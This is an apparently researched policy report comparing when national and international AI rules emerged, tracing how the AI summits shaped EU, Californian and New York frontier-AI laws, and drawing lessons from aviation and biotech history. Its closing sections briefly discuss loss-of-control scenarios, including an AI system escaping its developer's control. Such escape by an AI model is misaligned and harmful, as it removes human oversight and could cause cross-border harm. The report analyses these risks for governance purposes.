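The only treaty in the chronology is the Council of Europe's, which deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's 46 members negotiated the text with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States and Japan. The Council adopted it on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and had ten signatories that day, including the United States, Britain and the EU, Eunews (2024) reported.

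Countries that join the Council of Europe's AI convention must address risks from private companies as well as public bodies. For companies, they can either apply the convention's principles directly or take other suitable measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act.

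The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification of the AI convention on 15 May 2026. As of October, no one else had ratified it. A Council of Europe leaflet gives the number of signatories as 21, "including all G7 members", but France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature. China has not signed.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. After the EU's ratification it still needs at least four more, and at least three of those must come from members because the EU is not one. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which starts with the fifth ratification. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, it could not bind anyone before April 2027.

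The convention was adopted four weeks before the AI Act, but the Act entered into force first, in August 2024.

### The first frontier laws

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before chatbots were popular. Schiff notes that generative AI's sudden success in late 2022 surprised many of the EU officials working on the law, who quickly adapted their approach. The final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, and the duties in it began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document these models. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

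South Korea's Act mostly deals with AI in sensitive uses, such as health care, and with labels for generated content, but it also sets safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

California's SB 53 covers only frontier developers. The largest must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

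### Washington's voluntary framework

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. That left no general federal rule on frontier models.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). The government would vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, down from 90 days in a May draft. Participation was voluntary, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). A clause in both versions rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

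Trump's new structure resembles Biden's mandatory requirement less closely than PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) argues. Biden's order made companies report on their models but did not ask them to hand the models over before release. Trump's order asks for early access, which companies can refuse.

*President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) reports that agencies had to design the framework by 1 August. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system. That description had some basis, because ten days after the order the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. However, the department was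 using existing legal powers against one company, and other developers could not infer a general rule from its action. The framework is best classed as a soft instrument alongside a binding power that the government can use without warning.

Trump brought AI executives together in September to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

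Congress may go further. The newsletter Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), describes three proposals pending on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The other two are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

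### The UN's panel and the calls of autumn 2026

In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue about governing it (CADE, *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. They write one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The dialogue meets for up to two days a year. Both cover only non-military AI.

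The UN General Assembly adopted these terms without a vote, probably in part because they commit governments to little. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026, and the panel presented a preliminary report the same day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The report warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. The Assembly can decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Compact at the session beginning in September 2027.

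Some leaders wanted a stronger institution. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists signatories from twenty countries and the European Commission. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counts 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models pass certain capability thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list.

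France led the next attempt, the Paris Call of 9 November. Governments and companies signed the same text, as they had with the 1997 memorandum on internet domain names. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories, with six countries and ten companies. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain had joined, and the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer listed.

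Even the wording differs slightly between versions. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification.

Developers who signed the Paris Call committed to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. They also promised to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks means of enforcement. The complaint is fair, since the Call sets no penalties or deadlines. Its strictest promise is to comply with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so that promise means little in a country without such standards.

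On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged UN members to spend no more than a year developing a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and help for poorer countries. In the formal call from Bridgetown, he asked governments only to begin discussions. His term ends in December.

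President Macron told the same summit that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call. He also argued that access to markets should be conditional on accepting its principles. Such a condition would make the Call enforceable, but governments would have to impose it through national or EU law.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In aviation, it was mostly national authorities that held makers to account, even under ICAN's standards.

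### The three tests for AI in general

| Test | First national date | First international date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-rule | Singapore's framework, January 2019 | OECD principles, May 2019 | National leads by 4 months |
| Binding-law | China's algorithm rules in force, March 2022 | None in force | National leads by 4 years so far |
| Working-body | China's regulator under those rules, March 2022 | Global Partnership on AI, June 2020 | International leads by 2 years |

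If rules of any kind count, national and international AI rules began at practically the same time, and the gap is too small to support an argument about AI. Starting from the G7's Charlevoix text instead of the OECD principles would put international rules seven months ahead. Counting older national laws on self-driving cars would put national rules ahead again, but those laws cover a much narrower subject.

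The finding that national rules came first is much more secure for binding law, because no binding international rules on AI are in force. Even if the treaty were counted from its adoption in 2024, China's rules would still have come two years earlier.

By the working-body test, the international body did come first, but this is a weak reversal of the usual order. The Global Partnership on AI, an association of governments with expert groups and a secretariat at the OECD, had no power over companies, while the national regulator it is compared with did. If advisory bodies count on both sides, national bodies lead by two years, because Britain set up its advisory Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018.

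### The three tests for frontier AI

| Test | First national date | First international date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-rule | White House commitments, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | National leads by 3 months |
| Binding-law | US reporting duty, early 2024 | None in force | National leads by 2 years so far |
| Working-body | Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023 | Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | National leads by 1 year |

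National rules come first on all three tests, as the explanation based on private activity predicts. But the lead on the any-rule test is again only a few months. The White House commitments were promises by companies, and someone who doesn't consider them a government rule would start from Order 14110 instead, which has the same date as the G7 code. The result would then be a tie.

Britain's taskforce tested models but could not order companies to do anything. The EU's AI Office, set up early in 2024, is the first body with legal responsibility specifically for frontier models. Like the taskforce, it was set up before the international network, in its case some months earlier. The UN panel did not report until 2026.

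This report counts EU law as national. The EU's ratification of the Council of Europe convention fits that choice, because the Union joined as a single party and named its own AI Act as the law that would implement the treaty. If the AI Act counted as international, it would be the first binding international rule on frontier AI, in force from August 2024, but it would still come a few months after the American reporting duty. If one also excluded that duty because Trump later ended it, the first national rules would be the Californian and South Korean laws of January 2026, and international law would have come first by about 17 months.

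### The comparison that produces a reversal

None of the three tests compares a soft international instrument with a binding national one. The popular argument for a reversal does exactly this, by setting the Bletchley Declaration against California's statute. The result also depends on which national rule one picks:

| National rule | Date | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
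| China's generative AI measures | 10 July 2023 | Later by nearly 4 months |
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | Later by 3 months |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Later by 2 days |
| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024 | Earlier by 7 months |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 21 January 2025 | Earlier by nearly 15 months |
| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | Earlier by nearly 23 months |
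| Federal statute on frontier AI | None | Earlier by more than 3 years so far |

International AI rules came before national ones if and only if three conditions hold: a declaration counts as an international rule, only a statute or an EU regulation counts as a national one, and the statute or regulation must be aimed at frontier developers. Looking only at the United States lengthens the international lead, but the lead exists even when other countries are included.

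These conditions have some merit. Most frontier developers are American, and a statute is harder to undo than an executive order, such as the one Trump revoked in January 2025. China's measures were not written to address catastrophic risks from frontier models. American developers first came under a lasting law on frontier AI in 2025, after governments had been issuing declarations for years.

The two documents are still not equivalent, because Order 14110 had legal force for fifteen months and the Bletchley Declaration never had any. The national-first claim is usually about institutions, and the declaration is barely relevant to that claim because it set up no organisation and gave no one any authority.

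### Earlier meetings that came before major national rules

AI would not be unusual even under the lopsided comparison. Three older technologies also had an early international meeting or declaration, followed by major national rules.

| Meeting or declaration | Earlier national step | First major national rule afterwards | First binding international rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris conference, May 1910 | French customs circular, 1909 | British flying Act, June 1911: 1 year | Paris Convention in force, 1922: 12 years |
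| Atomic declaration, November 1945 | French atomic commission, October 1945 | US Atomic Energy Act, August 1946: 9 months | IAEA statute in force, 1957: 12 years |
| Asilomar, February 1975 | British research council's ban, 1974 | NIH Guidelines, June 1976: 16 months | Biodiversity convention in force, 1993: 18 years |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | EU AI Act, June 2024: 7 months | None after 3 years |

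In all four cases, at least one government had already taken a small or hurried step before the international meeting. National rules of some substance followed within about a year and a half of the meeting, while binding international rules took much longer or have not come yet. The four meetings are a biased sample, since people remember a conference when something follows it, but they are enough to show that AI is not the first field in which an early declaration came before the main national laws.

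The meetings were otherwise very different. Bletchley was the broadest, with both the United States and China present. Only European states attended the 1910 meeting, only three allies issued the atomic declaration, and Asilomar was a meeting of scientists.

But the other three were more specific. The 1910 conference failed because its delegates tried to bind one another. The Asilomar scientists matched safeguards to particular experiments, and the atomic declaration led to a UN commission ten weeks later. After Bletchley, UN members took 22 months to settle the terms of their AI panel, which can describe the risks of AI but is not allowed to tell governments what to do about them.

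## Did the AI summits shape the national laws that followed?

After the Bletchley summit, the EU, South Korea, California and New York adopted laws covering the most capable AI models. Unlike Canada's aviation regulations of 1920, these laws don't cite their sources clause by clause, so evidence that the summits influenced them has to come from distinctive wording and legislators' statements.

The easiest provision to trace is the safety framework, a document in which an AI company describes the severe dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them.

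### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

Companies began publishing such documents voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic published first, six weeks before the Bletchley summit. Its policy sorted models into safety levels by their dangerous capabilities, scheduled tests during training and committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind those capabilities. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit.

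Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government was already asking companies to publish their safety policies. It also issued its own paper on good practice, which recommended "responsible capability scaling", an idea very close to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and four more joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, commits the companies to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

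The table compares these texts with SB 53 and the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice. Developers can choose to follow the Code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

| Subject | Anthropic, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Safety levels based on dangerous capabilities | Thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | Tiers of risk, with criteria for accepting it | Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
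| Evaluation | Tests at each fourfold increase in computing | Before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Throughout a model's life, usually with outside evaluators | The developer describes its own method and its use of outsiders |
| If safeguards are inadequate | Pause | Do not develop or deploy | Do not proceed | No general rule |
| Publication | By choice | Framework by the Paris summit | Framework to the EU's AI Office, public summary if needed | Framework online, plus a report with each new model |

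The Seoul commitments and SB 53 are most similar on publication and differ most on what happens after a model crosses a threshold. SB 53 does not require a company to stop. But large developers must comply with their own frameworks, so one that wrote the Seoul promise to stop into its framework and then broke it could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The company could also change its framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

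### What Californian legislators cited

California considered mandatory safety protocols before the Seoul summit. SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required developers to adopt them before training a model and to undergo outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

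Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, says that SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the experts' report inspired the bill's criteria for which companies to cover. The duty to disclose thresholds was a committee amendment. To justify it, Bennett quotes Google and OpenAI documents in which each company reported that a model was close to one of the company's own thresholds. The legislative record therefore links this duty to company practice rather than to the Seoul summit.

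The definition of a frontier model comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Both texts use the words "quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" to set the threshold for training. The Seoul commitments contain no figure, and the EU's is ten times lower. Because the number is arbitrary, the match is good evidence of copying, as with the two-thirds rule for company directors in aviation.

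The findings in California's SB 53 may reflect the Seoul summit. In July 2025 they said that developers had "already voluntarily committed to creating safety and security protocols". The enacted version, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), calls published frameworks "an industry best practice" and adds that not all developers report enough. The bill's sponsors, quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), argued that the duty to publish was in line with commitments companies had already made. They didn't name Seoul but probably had it in mind, since most leading companies had promised there to publish such frameworks. They may instead have meant the White House commitments of 2023, although those did not ask for frameworks with thresholds.

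The companies' publication dates are better evidence of the Seoul summit's influence than these statements. Only three of the twelve companies that METR counted had a framework before the summit, and several of the other nine published theirs in February 2025, just before the Paris deadline. The deadline is the simplest explanation for that timing, though some of the nine might have published anyway. Without it, legislators might not have been able to call frameworks an industry practice.

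### How California and New York copied each other

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. That version banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes, including a duty to publish frameworks, according to the signing memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

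MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that wording from California's SB 53 replaced much of the RAISE Act's original text. The amended act lists the same ten topics for a framework as SB 53, in the same order and almost the same words (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Hochul said the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

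California also responded to New York. After a committee compared SB 53's deadline for reporting incidents with New York's much shorter one, SB 53's author agreed to a shorter deadline for urgent cases. The final law requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The sponsors of the RAISE Act were more explicit than California's about turning promises into law. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports that Assemblymember Alex Bores told CNBC that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law". In August 2025, Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes pointed out in the New York State Senate's *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had signed the EU's Code. The bill had already passed by then, so the Code could not have shaped its first version. But it gave the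 sponsors an answer to companies that called such rules unworkable, and may have helped persuade Hochul to sign.

Because New York took its final wording from California, the two laws can't count as two independent signs of Seoul's influence.

### Bletchley's words in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so the summits don't explain why the EU legislated. But the rules on general-purpose models came later, and negotiators settled them in December 2023, five weeks after the Bletchley summit.

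Recital 110 of the Act, one of the introductory passages that explain the law but are not binding, lists the dangers such models could pose and attributes the list to "international approaches". One danger is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration and is too unusual for the match to be a coincidence. Much of the rest of the list, including weapons development, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, closely follows the G7's code of conduct.

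The G7 had taken much of its list from the White House commitments, so some of this wording began in Washington and reached EU law through an international text. The recital helped determine which dangers companies must assess, though it adds no duties itself. The Code of Practice names four dangers that its signatories must always consider, and three of them (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) are on the recital's list.

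The evidence that Seoul influenced the Code is weaker. The AI Act required the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it organised the drafting, so the drafters very likely consulted the Seoul commitments. The commitments and the Code both require a framework, thresholds and a decision not to proceed if the risk is too high. But twelve companies had published frameworks by then, and the drafters could have taken these elements from them instead.

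### Did the companies keep their promises?

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original sixteen signatories in February 2025, when the Seoul deadline arrived. It found that most had not kept every part of the promise, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. This standard was strict, since Meta fell short of it despite having published a framework.

By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had failed to publish a frontier safety policy, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute as having published nothing. Counting IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices,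 brings the total to eight.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent. Many commitments were too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

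The authors accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores also measure only what companies wrote, and a company could test its models carefully but describe the process badly, or the reverse. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their frameworks, and proposes independent reviews to find out.

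### Did the laws fill the gaps?

The state laws require some companies to publish the frameworks they had previously only promised. SB 53 applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Several of the eight companies that published nothing, such as Inflection AI, are probably too small. IBM and Samsung earn enough, but the law covers them only if they have trained a model that large. The law therefore mainly binds companies that had already published. The EU has a lower training threshold and no revenue test, and Mistral AI has signed the Code.

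Vagueness remains a problem. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), whose president co-led California's expert group, points out that both state laws let companies choose their own methods and standards but then require them to keep to those choices. This gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to break. New York's version requires a company to describe its approach "in detail", which may help a little.

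An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required annual independent audits from 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) reports that legislators removed the audits to address opposition, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for relying on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions for enforcement. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and forbids false statements about compliance, so a company now risks more by ignoring its framework than it did under the Seoul commitments. Illinois later adopted the kind of audits California had dropped.

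### How the OECD's definition spread

Every AI law has to define what it covers, and many legislators have borrowed the OECD's definition. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The US Congress copied this almost word for word into the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021.

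The EU initially used a different definition. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI as software made with certain techniques, listed in an annex. During the negotiations, the definition moved closer to the OECD's. The OECD then revised its own definition on 8 November 2023, partly so that the EU could use it. Under the new version, a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and its objectives may be "explicit or implicit". The final Act uses nearly the same words, and recital 12 explains that the definition should match the work of international organisations. Since most EU members also belong to the OECD, European governments had a say in both definitions.

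California's definition, in SB 53, refers to an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to generate outputs. The quoted words match the 2023 guidance of NIST, the US standards agency, which had adapted them from the OECD's earlier definition. The rest follows the OECD's revised definition. New York copied California's version word for word.

The OECD's definition of AI is the clearest case of a non-binding international instrument shaping binding AI law. However, the OECD began this work years before the Bletchley summit, so the definition's influence can't be attributed to the summits. A definition also determines only what a law applies to, and countries that share one can still require very different things of developers.

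### The safety institutes and their new names

The government institutes that test AI models have a more direct link to the summits. At the Bletchley summit, Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), which has an annex on cooperation between such institutes. South Korea and Canada opened theirs in November 2024.

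The institutes' purposes soon changed. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, which would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. That June, the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The international network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

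The summits helped create the national AI safety institutes, but a new government could redirect its institute without consulting other countries. The institutes have had little effect on legislation, and that effect has not always favoured new laws. When Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he cited the American institute's work as an example of the evidence-based approach he said the bill lacked. His main objection was that the bill covered only the most expensive models, so he would probably have vetoed it anyway. South Korea, by contrast, established its institute in law through the AI Basic Act.

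### How much influence is there?

The texts show that the EU's AI Act took wording from the Bletchley Declaration and the G7's code. The Seoul summit probably helped the state laws indirectly, by giving companies a deadline for publishing frameworks that legislators could then make compulsory. The only evidence that the Seoul commitments shaped the thresholds in SB 53 or the structure of the EU's Code is that they are similar, and company policies explain the similarity at least as well. Testimony from the people who drafted these texts could change this assessment.

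The summits mostly passed on existing ideas. The list of dangers came largely from the White House commitments, and the idea of a framework came from companies. The summits' main contribution was to spread both to more companies and countries.

According to the UK government, 27 nations agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI help with building biological and chemical weapons. The Paris summit did not produce any. The American state laws leave each company to set its own thresholds, so two developers whose models reach the same dangerous capability can have different obligations to the public.

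## Does a long wait for international institutions show that a technology was manageable?

Some people take comfort from the national-first order. Their argument has three premises:

1. Earlier technologies went years without effective international institutions.
2. National rules kept those technologies under control in the meantime.
3. No catastrophe followed.

The conclusion that the lack of an AI treaty is no cause for alarm also depends on the unstated premise that AI resembles the earlier technologies in whatever way made them manageable.

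Earlier technologies mostly went years without effective international institutions, though aviation is a poor example because ICAN was operating from 1922. It is much harder to say whether national rules kept these technologies under control, even for American flying, where the figures are best.

### American accident figures before and after 1926

There is no good baseline for judging the Air Commerce Act, because evidence from before it comes from scattered counts. The accident figures in Historical Statistics, a standard collection of American data, begin in 1927 (*Air, Series Df1112-1245*).

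Time's *aeronautics dangerous gypsies* reports an accident count for 1922 by the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, an industry group. Established companies operated half of the roughly 1,200 civil aeroplanes flying in the United States and had 12 accidents, which injured seven people. "Gypsy" pilots, who bought old government aircraft cheaply and sold rides wherever they could, had 122 accidents, which injured 100. The count doesn't include how far each group flew, and the chamber had a reason to make the gypsies look dangerous, but a tenfold difference is hard to dismiss. The established companies inspected their aircraft and used experienced pilots before any federal law required it.

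The government's airmail pilots also had a good record. They flew through 1922 without a fatal accident, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Mail Fiasco*. For a single year in the mid-1920s, *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925* gives one fatal accident in about 2.5 million miles, a third of them flown at night. That is 0.4 per million miles, less than half the rate of the scheduled airlines in 1929, three years after the Act. One accident is too few for a reliable rate, but the comparison shows that careful flying was possible without the Act and that the Act did not guarantee it.

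The table shows how scheduled domestic airlines did after the Act. The passenger figures from 1933 onwards come from Time's *science safety upstairs*.

| Year | Fatal accidents per million miles flown | Passenger-miles per passenger death |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 0.94 | No figure |
| 1930 | 0.28 | 3.5 million |
| 1933 | 0.18 | 22 million |
| 1936 | 0.13 | 10 million |
| 1939 | 0.02 | 82 million |

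Airline flying became much safer, but passenger deaths fluctuated from year to year. Nine fatal accidents killed eight passengers in 1933, and eight accidents killed 44 in 1936. The safety record of 1939 was also partly luck, since one more crash of a full, average-sized airliner would have more than halved the distance flown per death.

Private flying became safer more slowly than airline travel. It had one fatal accident per 383,000 miles in 1929, one per 391,000 in 1933 and one per 917,000 in 1939. Stricter rules for airlines may explain part of the difference, but airlines also gained radio, larger aircraft and lit airways. The federal government built the airways under the same Act, so some of the airlines' improvement may have come from its spending rather than its safety rules.

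These figures show that flying could become safer under national law while the United States stayed outside ICAN. They do not show how many accidents the Act prevented, or whether membership would have prevented more. They also leave out war. Bombing, which air navigation laws did not cover, killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the Second World War. Whether aviation avoided a catastrophe in its first decades depends on whether military use counts.

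### No known harm from recombinant DNA

The clean record of early recombinant DNA research has two simple explanations. Either the new microbes were dangerous and containment kept them in the laboratory, or they were never very dangerous. We would expect a clean record in both cases, so it hardly helps us choose between them.

Suppose a technique is equally likely to be harmless or to be dangerous but governed by good rules, which have a 95 percent chance of preventing any harm. If no harm occurs, the chance that the technique is harmless rises only from 50 to 51 percent. A technology can also go many years without a disaster even when the yearly risk is high. If the chance of a disaster were 14 percent every year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of going twenty years without one.

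The relaxation of the NIH Guidelines is better evidence. NIH exempted research with K12, the usual host, in 1981. If containment had been the only thing protecting people from dangerous microbes, accidents should have become more common after that, but UNIDO's later review found no evidence of harm. This suggests that the hazard from K12 was small. It is weak evidence about work with highly dangerous pathogens, which the Asilomar scientists had wanted to postpone.

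If recombinant DNA posed a small hazard, it was manageable almost regardless of who regulated it, and the case is no evidence that national rules can handle a large hazard.

### Harms that national internet rules did not contain

In May 2000 a malicious program called the Love Bug spread by email from the Philippines to millions of computers worldwide. Philippine prosecutors dropped the charges against the main suspect because the country had no law against releasing one. The United States had passed a general computer crime law 14 years earlier and Britain ten years earlier, but neither made up for the lack of a Philippine law.

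WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, hit computers in about 150 countries in May 2017. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, where their police could arrest nobody. The Budapest Convention had been in force for nearly 13 years when the attack happened, but North Korea had not joined it. International rules therefore failed here too, and an AI treaty would probably fail in the same way if the country responsible for the harm had not joined.

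Some harms came from ordinary use of a legal service. In Myanmar, people used Facebook to incite violence against the Rohingya minority, and the company acknowledged in 2018 that it had not done enough to prevent this. Facebook was subject mainly to American law, and Myanmar, where the victims lived, had little power over the company.

National rules on the internet therefore worked only by a low standard, in that society survived and people kept using the technology.

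### Why survival is weak evidence

Historians can study only technologies that civilisation survived. If ten technologies had each carried a 20 percent chance of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving all ten would have been about 11 percent, but anyone alive afterwards would still find that civilisation had survived all ten.

This bias applies only to the most extreme outcomes. If a laboratory accident had killed a million people, historians would still have been around to record it. If small disasters are usually more common than large ones, the absence of small ones is some evidence that the risk of a large one was also low.

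A long wait for international institutions does not show that a technology was manageable if it becomes dangerous suddenly, after years of causing only minor harm. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect AI to follow this pattern. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk that AI could cause human extinction. They think the hardest problems in making AI act as people intend will probably appear only once systems are so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

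Aviation regulators, by contrast, could learn from one failure at a time, and even from false alarms. In September 1940 passengers on an American Airlines flight told the pilot that an engine seemed to be on fire. The pilot shut the engine down and landed at Louisville. Federal investigators found no trace of fire, and a test flight in the same aircraft showed that the passengers had seen a loose strip of grey tape fluttering in the sunset light.

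Most AI accidents will probably be local enough for regulators to learn from them too. The objection concerns the few that might not be, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. The first victims may also be in other countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that AI can cause harm outside the country where a company built or trained it. The victims' government may then have no power to apply what it learns.

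### How much changes during a year of delay

If a technology changes slowly, an international institution that takes ten years to build will be ready in time. The average American airliner had about seven seats in 1932 and fifteen in 1939, so aviation regulators dealt with fairly similar aircraft from one year to the next.

AI changes much faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that it falls about sixfold. Governments took 32 months to get from the Bletchley summit to the first report of the UN's scientific panel in July 2026, in which the panel warned that safeguards were falling behind. At the slower rate, the computation needed for a given ability would have fallen about nineteenfold in that time.

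Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of average progress. A larger jump could follow if AI systems take over AI research. Some independent experts' median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2028 to 2033. These forecasts may be wrong, but an institution started in 2026 that took ten years to build would not be ready until 2036, after all of those dates.

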